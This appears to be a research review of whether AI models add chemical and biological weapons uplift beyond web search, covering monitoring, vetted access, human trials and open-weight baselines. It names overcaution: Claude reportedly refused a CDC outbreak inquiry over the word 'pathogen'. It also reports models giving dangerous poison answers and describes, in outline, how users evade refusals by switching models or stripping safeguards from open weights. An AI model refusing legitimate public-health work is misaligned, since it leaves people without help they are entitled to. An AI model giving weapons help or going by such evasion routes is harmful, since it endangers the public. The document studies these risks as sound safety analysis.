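Account monitoring relies on patterns across messages, so it can catch a user whose individual messages all look acceptable. A single question about how a poison works could come from a crime novelist, but that becomes less likely if the same account spends weeks asking how to obtain the poison and avoid detection. However, a pattern takes time to form, and the user may be getting answers in the meantime.

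*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026. It reported that hundreds of people around the world were known to have asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons. Much of the company's published testing, however, is about biology. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter.

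The users lost their accounts, but the Journal reported that nobody notified the authorities. OpenAI said it refers such cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. It also said it trains its models to decline harmful requests and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian article on the same investigation, describes a user who received detailed instructions for making a poison and then said they wanted to kill their parents. It reports that AI companies routinely ban people who make such requests, but that no US law directly requires the companies to tell the authorities. In May 2026, Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require them to report evidence of dangerous threats.

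In these cases, monitoring caught something the refusals had missed, but apparently after the users had read the answers. A ban can prevent follow-up questions, but it comes too late to keep the information from a poisoner who needed only one answer.

The figure of "hundreds" includes only people who came to somebody's attention, so it doesn't show what share of such users OpenAI finds. It also doesn't show how many could have found the same instructions elsewhere. The subheading of Pearl's article suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models. OpenAI has changed its models and safeguards since the summer of 2025, so its monitoring may work differently now.

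Web search gives a monitor more to examine, because the AI company can see the agent's queries and the pages it opened as well as the conversation. But if a user does the reading in an ordinary browser, the company has no record of it, and what remains in the account may look harmless.

Verified access uses evidence about a person to relax the safeguards for those with a good reason to ask. Digi.no reports that earlier in 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried to use Claude while tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship, and the model refused questions that contained the word "pathogen". If Anthropic had vetted the agency beforehand, it could have turned off the safeguard that blocked those questions, as OpenAI does to some extent for approved customers in its trusted-access programme.

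*Deep Ignorance* proposes a version of this that relies on filtered models' ability to use information they retrieve. A company could leave dual-use material out of a model's training data, store it in a separate database, and connect the model to the database only for trusted users. Everyone else would get the model without the database. This would work best for material that isn't on the open web, since an untrusted user with a search tool could still find the rest. It would also work better for closed models than for open-weight ones, which users can connect to any source they like.

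Vetting would be harder in chemistry than in a small specialist field because many people have an ordinary reason to ask about hazardous substances, from pharmaceutical chemists to warehouse managers who need to know which drums to keep apart. If a programme admitted only large institutions, most of these people would still get the standard refusals. Admitting everybody with a plausible job title would make vetting a weak check.

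### Checks on materials and laboratories

A person with good instructions may still have to buy chemicals and equipment. A supplier that checks who its customers are and why they want a product can stop someone who got the instructions from a model, a search engine or a library book. These checks work equally well whether or not the model can search the web, and they also apply to users of open-weight models.

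Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, will need similar checks as they spread. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, cites an analysis noting that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another. The analysis proposes that these laboratories verify customers' identities and form a security consortium, modelled on how companies that make DNA to order regulate themselves.

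The comparison with DNA is imperfect. A DNA company can compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms, whereas a chemical supplier can't tell from an order for a common industrial chemical what the buyer will do with it. A cloud laboratory has more information than a chemical supplier because it receives the whole procedure, and it could run something like Shao's screening system on that procedure before the machines start.

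The working group that advised the OPCW recommends that the organisation systematically track the development of automated laboratories, run exercises based on realistic uses, and help identify rules that would prevent misuse without holding back research. It also wants the OPCW to develop indicators of AI misuse and share them with member states. Much of this protection has so far only been proposed.

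Material controls are also weakest for the simplest attacks, because someone who misuses a product they already have at home or work doesn't need to order anything.

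## What trials with people show a model adds to a search engine

Safeguards on a model do little good unless the model adds to what people can already do with a search engine. Researchers have tested whether it does in trials with people, but few trials have covered chemistry. Most concern biology, and in most of them the participants only wrote plans or answered questions.

### Attack plans in chemistry

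In the largest trial to include chemistry, Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants write attack plans with either a search engine or an unreleased Amazon model. The participants were spread over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Those in the chemical scenario needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a degree in it. This excluded complete beginners, who the team thought could not act on a model's advice, and trained chemists, who already knew much of what it could provide.

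The 137 people in the chemical scenario played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties at a public event. One group of 47 spent six hours writing a plan with a search engine, and a second group of 45 did the same with the model. A third group of 45 wrote a plan with a search engine, then spent four hours on another day revising it with the model.

This design allows two comparisons. The first, between the 45 people who started with the model and the 92 who started with a search engine, measures how much the model helps someone write a plan from scratch. The second, between the returning group's two versions, measures how much the model helps someone improve a plan they already have.

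At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan, after the trial's staff had removed remarks that would have shown whether it involved the model. The experts judged the instruction to be at least as good as an expert teacher's in 69% of the chemical plans that people wrote or revised with the model. That was the highest share for any of the four weapon types, compared with 19% for biology.

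The team found no technical uplift in chemistry. Some operational scores, which cover matters such as avoiding the police, rose when people revised their plans with the model. The rise was too small to count as material uplift under the team's criteria, which only the radiological scenario met.

The findings of expert-level instruction and no technical uplift are compatible, because the experts rated instruction only in plans that involved the model. Nobody checked how many search-engine users had found equally good instruction in a textbook or a university's lecture notes. The 69% therefore describes how well the model explains chemistry, and only the comparison between groups shows whether the model helped its users write better plans.

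The same problem affects the estimates of whether the plans would work. Technical experts gave the model-assisted chemical plans an average 11% chance of delivering the weapon and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties. Gupta's team compared these figures with a database of 387 past chemical plots, in which 55% led to the use of a chemical and 3% to at least 100 casualties. The experts' estimates were well below the historical rate for delivery and above it for casualties, but neither comparison involves a search engine, so neither measures uplift. The estimates also look unreliable, because the experts apparently assumed that almost every successful release would cause mass casualties, whereas only about one chemical attack in 20 in the database caused at least 100.

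### How large an effect the trial could miss

The team's strict criteria for material uplift prevent false alarms but can miss real effects. One required a difference of at least a tenth of the scale.

On a percentage scale, the threshold of one tenth is ten points. The technical experts gave the chemical plans that people wrote from scratch with the model an average 12% chance of delivering the weapon, so plans written with a search engine would have had to average 2% or less for the difference to meet that threshold. An increase from 4% to 12% would have tripled the chance, but the eight-point difference would still have been too small.

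The groups were also fairly small. Suppose accuracy scores had a standard deviation of two points on a ten-point scale, and the team corrected for 20 comparisons. With 45 plans in one group and 92 in the other, a true improvement of one point, the smallest that could count as material, would be statistically significant less than 40% of the time. It would also have to appear in the second comparison.

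In the second comparison, the returning group had four more hours to work on their plans, and no group spent the same extra time with a search engine. Some of the improvement in the operational scores may therefore have come from the extra time.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether the people with the model could use a search engine too. It describes the other participants as having a search engine "instead" of the model and doesn't state whether the model could search the web. If the model replaced the search engine, the trial may have underestimated what a model adds for someone who has both.

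*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same trial, though it gives the number of participants as nearly 800. The same consultancy, Nemesys Insights, worked on both, and both found material uplift only in the radiological scenario. If it is the same trial, the model was Nova 2.0 Lite, which scored 71% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemical knowledge but only 49% on a test of finding the error in a laboratory procedure. Much more capable models are now on the market, so the result in chemistry may already be out of date.

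Krishna and colleagues credit the low chemical result to Amazon's "existing safety systems", which suggests that at least some safeguards were on. The trial can't support that explanation, because no group used an unrestricted version of the model. The safeguards may have kept the scores down, or the model may have had little to add even without them.

### The trials of 2024

Meta's 2024 trial of its Llama 3 models is less well documented but more directly relevant to search. Pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. In the control condition, pairs had only the internet. In the other condition, pairs also had a version of Llama 3 that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had preloaded.

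Experts scored the plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy and the chance of escaping detection. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it looked at the chemical and biological scenarios separately. It said its sample was large enough but didn't report the number of teams or the size of the differences, so outsiders can't tell how large an effect the trial might have missed. It also didn't say whether the model's safeguards were on. Still, this is the only one of these trials in which people are known to have planned chemical attacks with a model that could search the web.

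The other three trials from that year, which Peppin and colleagues relied on, dealt mainly with biology. In the one run by RAND, an American research institute, 45 people with varying experience of biology and language models worked in 15 teams. Every team had the internet, and some also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts saw no significant difference in viability between the plans made with the model and those made without it (p = 0.64). A gap at least as large as the one observed would be common even if the model made no difference.

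OpenAI's trial was larger, with 50 experts and 50 students. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4 or a research variant of it. Gupta and colleagues summarise the result as mild uplift at most, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Anthropic's trial was the smallest of the three but had the most useful design. It divided 30 experts into three groups. One used a version of Claude 3 trained to be harmless, another used a version trained only to be helpful, and the third presumably had no model. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the safeguards, which most other trials can't do.

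With about ten people in each group, however, such a trial could reliably detect only a very large difference, about the gap between an average participant and one in the top tenth. Gupta's team lists the result as no significant uplift, so the trial could hardly have shown how much uplift the safeguards removed.

Anthropic got a different result in its 2025 trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, which used Claude without its safeguards. Gupta and colleagues report that participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.70 times as high with the less capable Sonnet 4. The groups were again small, so these ratios are rough, but they suggest that the null results of 2024 were partly due to weak models.

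### Better answers to hard questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large effect when they gave 57 biology novices questions with known answers. Ten of the novices, most of them with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology or film, spent two months on written questions, such as working out what had gone wrong in a virology experiment. They alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with or without models.

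The people without models could search the internet but had to avoid AI-written summaries. The people with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The models had their safeguards on. Participants used Gemini Deep Research, which could search the web and write a report on what it found, on 37.5% of the tasks for which they had models.

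Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with models, a factor of about 3.4. The team's main result, that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models, is a ratio of odds. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts with the internet scored 22.2%. The novices beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took, but they had more time. On the virology test, they could spend up to an hour and a half on each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

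On one long task, the models made no clear difference. Both groups received the scientific paper describing the central method, and the group without models averaged 58.2%, against 53.4% for the group with them. Zhang's team thinks providing the paper changed the task from finding the right literature to understanding it. If so, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from locating public information that a novice with a search engine would struggle to find or recognise. The evidence for this is weak, because some models refused to help with the task and the team accidentally omitted part of the question from the participants' instructions.

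The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices using models scored 42.2%. People who were better at using models, or more willing to trust them, might therefore have gained more.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help people with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet, including YouTube, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off, although the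 models may still have refused some requests.

The participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Staff gave them safety training and told them the goal of each task, but not how to do it. The participants had to find a procedure and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. The team had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

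Results on the separate tasks were somewhat better for the models. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that 69% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. The figures were 18% and 12% for producing the virus, and 16% and 18% for assembling DNA. None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants, but the difference in growing cells was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%).

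Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task must have completed the first four. In a statistical analysis that pooled the tasks, the team estimated that the success rate on a typical task would be 1.42 times as high with models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models probably helped a little, and a very large effect on this kind of work is unlikely.

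The chat records suggest that the models didn't help more because they often got wrong the specific sequences and reagents needed to assemble DNA, though they could explain how to grow cells step by step. People with models asked for their first materials sooner but were no quicker to ask for the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette.

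Smaller laboratory trials are no more conclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which five people had the internet and five had both the internet and ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group had one more person complete the work than the internet-only group. Gupta and colleagues also list a 2025 Anthropic laboratory trial with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift.

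### Why both results can be true

Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used models of the same generation, so the models can't explain why one team saw a large effect and the other didn't. The tasks are a better explanation. A test ends when the participant has the right answer, but in a laboratory that person still has to do the work. As a simplification:

> Share who succeed = share who find a workable procedure × share of those who can carry it out

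In an hour or two, perhaps 5% of novices find the right answer with a search engine and 17% with a model, as in the tests. Given eight weeks to read, watch videos and learn from failed attempts, far more will find a workable procedure. Suppose 60% find one with a search engine and 75% with a model, and a tenth of those who find one can carry it out. Then 6% succeed with a search engine and 7.5% with a model. The model's advantage shrinks from 3.4 times to 1.25 times, or about one extra success in a group of 77 people.

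*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories. It recommends measuring separately how much a model helps people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out the work and recover from failure. Zhang's team mostly measured the first three, while Hong's team measured the combined result of all five.

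A correct answer may also leave the user with little understanding. In experiments published in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that people learned less deeply about everyday subjects from a model's summary than from an ordinary web search. They attribute this to people not having to find and combine sources themselves. No one asked for anything dangerous, so the experiments did not involve safeguards.

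Following a model's advice without understanding it is less of a problem on a test than in a laboratory. One of Zhang's participants felt they were "more finding answers than learning the underlying principles", but still benefited from the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. But when a model recommends the wrong reagent, as often happened in the DNA task, someone who has only followed its advice may not notice the mistake. The novices in the tests also judged their answers poorly. When they had models and reported complete confidence, they scored only about 45% on average.

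The difference between tests and laboratory work doesn't fully explain why the trials' results differ, because the Amazon trial also took place on paper and found no material uplift in biology. Its model was probably weaker than the ones Zhang's participants used. The trial also relied on experts' opinions of whole plans, which are less sensitive than an answer key. A novice could get several more details right without an expert thinking the attack much more likely to succeed.

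None of these trials had novices make a chemical, although Active Site names chemical synthesis as a skill that future trials could test. Synthesis also takes manual skill and judgement, so models might again help less in the laboratory than on paper. Planning is a larger share of the task for someone who misuses a chemical they can buy, so the trials with written plans may be the better guide to that case. Of those, only Amazon's and Meta's included chemistry.

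### Whether safeguards got in the way

The table shows whether the models in each trial had safeguards. "Not stated" means the detail is missing from the trial's report or, for the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic trials, from the two reviews that describe them.

| Trial | Participants | Safeguards | Could the model search the web? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, attack plans | Some training in the field, no degree | Apparently on | Not stated |
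| Meta, 2024 | Pairs with little or no scientific training | Not stated | Yes |
| RAND, 2024 | Mixed experience | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | On for one version, off for the other | Not stated |
| Biology questions | 57 novices | On | Yes, with one of the tools |
| Laboratory work | 153 novices | Classifiers off | Not stated |

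Only Zhang and colleagues report what participants wrote about safeguards. They found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and concluded that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in biology. The figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the questions after each task didn't ask about refusals. Participants wrote freely about their experience, and an AI model searched their notes for complaints about safety filters, so anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it was counted as having had no difficulty.

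The counts have other problems. The percentages fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so some were probably counted more than once. The same automated analysis recorded refusals by a model in 22.1% of cases in the control condition, where participants had no models, compared with 24.7% for participants who did.

Most of the questions also resembled ordinary problems in a biology course or laboratory, which a well-designed safeguard should allow. The long task involved designing a new biological agent, so it was closer to something a model should refuse. When Zhang's team gave this task to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. A person with access to all four could have used the other two, so protection against such a user depends on the most permissive model available.

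Amazon's trial offers more direct evidence that safeguards can reduce uplift. After finding material uplift in the radiological scenario, the company trained the model on examples of the kind of help that had caused it and updated its content moderation system. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up testing by the same method, but they don't give the new scores or the number of participants. The original result was only slightly above the threshold, so a small drop would have been enough to bring it below. They report no before-and-after test for chemistry.

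## Whether a search engine is the right comparison

Uplift is a difference between two scores, so it depends on the comparison group's tools as well as on the model. Most of the trials gave that group ordinary web search, which was a natural choice in 2023, when the main alternative to a chatbot was a page of links. Today search engines write their own answers and anyone can download a capable model, so a person whom one chatbot refuses has more alternatives than the comparison group had in most trials.

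### Search engines that write answers

Google and other search engines now put a summary above many of their results. A language model writes it from pages the engine has found, so someone who uses a search engine may be using a model with web search without having chosen to.

Some researchers have deliberately kept AI-written search summaries out of the comparison. The control group in the trial by Gupta and colleagues had what the paper calls a "traditional search engine", and Zhang and colleagues told the novices who had no language model to avoid AI-written summaries. This is a clean way to measure what language models add to a list of links, but a poorer guide to what a person would do next if a chatbot refused to help them today.

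The older measure of uplift combines two gains:

> Uplift over links = [S(chatbot) − S(search with AI answers)] + [S(search with AI answers) − S(links)]

Suppose users score 10 with a search engine that returns only links, 16 with one that also writes answers, and 20 with a chatbot. The chatbot adds 10 points over links but only 4 over the answer-writing search engine, which is the kind people have now. A developer deciding how much its own chatbot adds should look at the 4 points, since users could get the rest elsewhere. A government asking how far language models have changed the danger should look at all 10, because language models also write the search engine's answers.

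For hazardous chemistry, the split depends on how often search engines write answers to dangerous questions, which none of the experiments on search and refusal tested. The closest evidence is discouraging, because Nawal and colleagues found that reading a web page made some models, including Google's Gemini models, more compliant.

A search engine can leave out the summary and show only links. If it does this reliably for dangerous questions, a comparison with links-only search is still accurate for the questions that matter here, even though it is out of date for most others. A new trial could settle this cheaply by giving the comparison group a current search engine with summaries switched on and recording how often they appeared.

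### When anyone can download a similar model

In his 2024 framework, Stewart asked how practical it is to control a model's output when open models are increasingly common. The same thought can be put as a calculation. If a user can turn to a downloadable model, the safeguards on a closed one are worth only what they withhold beyond it:

> Effect of safeguards = S(unrestricted closed model) − the higher of S(safeguarded closed model) and S(best downloadable model)

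All three scores include web search. Suppose a user would score 30 with the unrestricted model and 25 with the safeguarded one. The safeguards seem to lower the user's score by 5 points. But if the same user could score 28 with a downloadable model, the safeguards lower it by only 2, and if the user could score 30, they don't lower it at all. The formula assumes that the user can find and run the downloadable model, and that using it together with the safeguarded model is no better than using the better of the two alone.

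*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, a closed model's safeguards keep an ability out of reach for a year at most, unless the safeguards on open models also hold. The paper also says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

Developers of open-weight models make a similar comparison when they assess the marginal risk of their own releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that a model adds very little risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. They also note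 that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a company applies the argument to chemistry. Reflection rated the effect of Beam, its first open-weight model, on chemical-weapons risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or expand the threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". The baseline is therefore other open-weight models rather than a search engine.

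The published evidence for this rating comes mostly from one test, the 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions in a benchmark called WMDP. Beam answered 62.4% correctly. The models in the comparison scored from 58.6% to 78.2%, and guessing would score 25%. Reflection also cites an unnamed outside evaluation, the practical barriers to misuse, and the wide availability of similar models.

The result supports the narrow claim that Beam's knowledge of hazardous chemistry is no greater than that of its rivals. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored almost 16 points higher, and people could already download it. But the test can't support Reflection's further conclusion that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". The test's makers left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish, so knowledge of that material wouldn't raise a model's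 score.

The test also didn't involve web search. Reflection used software to read which of four letters Beam gave the highest probability, so Beam couldn't look anything up or reason at length before answering. But the company built Beam to work as an agent, and its training included web search. Models might rank differently if they were compared as search agents helping a person with a practical problem.

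In biology, Reflection went further and ran a small trial. Twenty people without a scientific education spent five hours planning the laboratory reconstruction of a historical virus, ten with Beam and ten with a rival open model, Kimi K3. The trial had no group with only a search engine. Eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero, and the average scores were 6.6 for Kimi and 0.4 for Beam. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

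That is reasonable for the typical participant, because a person who scores zero with a model can't have gained anything from it. It is less reassuring for exceptions such as the Kimi user who scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Without a search-only group, there is no way to tell whether that score was due to the model or the person.

### How one release can excuse the next

Comparing each model only to the last can hide a large total increase made up of small steps. Suppose five developers, one after another, each release a model that raises a user's score by 4 points out of 100 over the best one available. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, and each increase would fall below Amazon's threshold of a tenth of the scale. Together, the five models raise the score by 20 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues both warn of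 this.

Beam's biology results show how a small increase in capability can pass unnoticed. Reflection AI reports that Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 models, with the next at 60.7%. A difference that small means nothing by itself, and the company fairly called Beam comparable to the others. But the next developer can now compare its model with Beam's slightly higher score.

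The usual reply, that withholding one model changes little while the others remain available, is correct. In the example, the fifth developer could prevent only 4 of the 20 points. The reply is stronger when the other models rarely refuse. Beam refused 64.6% of a set of high-risk biological requests, while ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or less, so a user whom Beam turned away could switch to another model.

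The reply has two weaknesses, though. It applies only to a single decision made after the others are fixed, but developers who release models in the same year are partly making those decisions together. It also assumes that models with equal scores are interchangeable, when one may be much cheaper to run. Reflection says that Beam needs three to four times less computing than many models of its class. That could give more people access to the same knowledge, although a model with 501 billion parameters is still far too large for an ordinary home computer.

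Tse's team thinks the largest models are mainly a risk when well-resourced groups use them, because running and modifying them takes a lot of hardware and expertise. However, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for less skilled people to use, and the developer can't recall either version.

The baseline itself may never have been safe. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models, 13 of them downloadable. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most belonged in its "yellow zone", where it calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A developer can't control the deployment of a model that people have already downloaded. If a new model is no worse than such models, that is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, though it may still be a good argument that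 it makes little difference.

Developers' own rules allow the comparison to different degrees:

- OpenAI gave it more weight for its open-weight gpt-oss models than for earlier releases, because the company can do so little after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares them with other open and closed models in biology and cybersecurity, but not in chemistry.
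- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets a condition that doesn't mention rivals. The company may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.
- *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy hosted by the evaluator METR, requires protections such as encryption for unreleased model weights, but only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. There is little point in locking up something worse than what anyone can download.
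- Tse's team, which includes staff of Z.AI, would let a model well below the frontier pass with lighter checks. They want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated gains call for a stricter threshold.

Z.AI has an interest in such rules because it releases open-weight models. It let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after its safety evaluations, citing dual-use risks. Once the weights were public, GLM-5.3 became part of the baseline for Beam, regardless of how carefully it had been released.

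*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that precedent doesn't justify releasing a model, and that openness should depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. A less demanding remedy would be for developers to report how each release compares with the best model already available and with web search as it was before language models. The first comparison would show what the decision to release changes, and the second how much the field has advanced since then.

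### What different users lack

A baseline also depends on the user. A chemist and an English graduate can open the same journal article, but only the chemist can use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the size of uplift may depend on what users already know, so a single figure for all users can mislead.

People with no training don't know which questions to ask, can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and have no practical skill. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, there is a large gap between describing a dangerous design with a model's help and carrying it out, especially for people without relevant expertise.

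People with some knowledge of chemistry can follow a written procedure and may notice when an answer makes no sense. They are more likely to lack a particular fact, or the experience to work out why something failed, and a model can supply some of both. Amazon's trial found no technical uplift in chemistry, but it recruited only from the less knowledgeable end of this group.

Experts already have knowledge and judgement in their own field and can search its literature well, so a model adds less there. It may still save them time or help them with a neighbouring field they never studied.

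Skill is also only part of what an attacker needs. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He wants developers to state these before a test begins, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a developer can report that a model poses little risk without saying which attackers it would help.

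In a 2024 article, the chemist Ryan Stendall, Martin and Sandbrink examined how models might help people become competent enough to carry out a chemical attack. *Author Interview* (Bajema, 2024) summarises an interview in which Stendall calls chemical weapons the "lowest hanging fruit" for malicious actors because they are simpler and more accessible than nuclear or biological weapons. His team also found that models refused some requests about chemical weapons but answered others that were just as serious. He recommends thorough testing before release, regulation of chemistry agents, stronger safety norms among open-source developers, and security training for scientists.

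If success requires a minimum level of competence, help matters most to people just below that level. People far below it can improve a lot and still fail, and people above it could have succeeded without help. The number of extra successes in each group is the number of people trying multiplied by the increase in their chance of success. The figures below are invented to illustrate this calculation.

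| Group | People trying | Chance with search | Chance with a model | Extra successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Some chemistry | 50 | 2% | 6% | 2 |
| Experts | 5 | 30% | 40% | 0.5 |

Here the model doubles the total number of successes, from 3.5 to 7, and more than half of the increase comes from the 50 people with some chemistry. In a trial that recruited only untrained people, the success rate would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, which no trial of realistic size could detect. Even for the rise from 2% to 6%, a trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

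### An organisation with trained scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what a group with expertise can still lack. It used a nerve agent to attack the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people and making thousands ill. For the study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult.

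CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study, describes an organisation that hindered its own weapons programmes. Its senior leaders ran the programmes themselves, even driving the trucks, and often exaggerated their progress to please the cult's head. Police pursued the group laxly, but their occasional actions disrupted it enough that it shelved the programmes several times. The work continued because the cult persisted through repeated failures.

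The cult's expertise also had limits. Its lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, was a virologist, while the cult was trying to grow bacteria, and the biological programme failed. Danzig thought chemistry was more forgiving for people with the right training, because growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel. Even so, Miotto's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* attributes the relatively low casualties of chemical and biological terrorism from the 1980s to the 2000s mainly to the specialised knowledge needed to turn an agent into an effective weapon.

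A modern model might have helped Endo with an unfamiliar branch of biology, but it could have done little about police attention or subordinates who misled their leader. The cult carried out its chemical attacks without any language model, and largely before the web was widely used, so the baseline danger from a group like this was already high. A large sect's difficulties may also be a poor guide to those of one person, since the bomb-maker in the case Brent and McKelvey describe had no subordinates to mislead him.

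### Whether trials of novices miss the main danger

One objection to how researchers usually measure uplift draws on cases like Aum. Experts know what to ask and can discard wrong answers, so they may benefit from a model well before novices do. If developers wait for a trial to show that untrained people succeed, people with partial training may already have had useful help for some time, even while trials with novices found no effect.

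It still makes sense to study novices because they greatly outnumber experts, so a small change in their chances of success could matter more in total. Experts also start from a higher baseline, which leaves less room for a model to help. The objection is probably strongest for people with intermediate skill, who can act on advice but still need it.

The 2024 trials that included experts used much weaker models. Experts are also hard to compare, since a new graduate and a professor with 20 years in the laboratory may both qualify. Researchers could address this by comparing each expert's own performance on two matched, harmless tasks, one done with search alone and one with search and a model, and varying the order. In chemistry, the tasks could involve fixing a failed reaction, which would test the kind of help that worries people who hold the guidance view.

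### The Las Vegas explosion

On New Year's Day 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Its driver, US Army Special Forces soldier Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before. The blast caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), an Associated Press report.

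Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* quotes Sheriff Kevin McMahill, who called the use of AI a "game changer" and said it was the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

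Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account. Police released some of the requests but none of the answers, according to the Australian Computer Society's article *ChatGPT used to plan Vegas Cybertruck blast*. The account is quite plausible, though, since several of the reported questions were about legal products and ordinary purchases.

If OpenAI is right that the information was already public, a determined person could have found each fact without ChatGPT. It would still be unclear whether he would have found them all, how long it would have taken him, and whether the model helped him choose between them or fit them together. Uplift depends on what a particular user can do with the information, not just on whether it is public. The novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues had access to the whole internet and still got most answers wrong.

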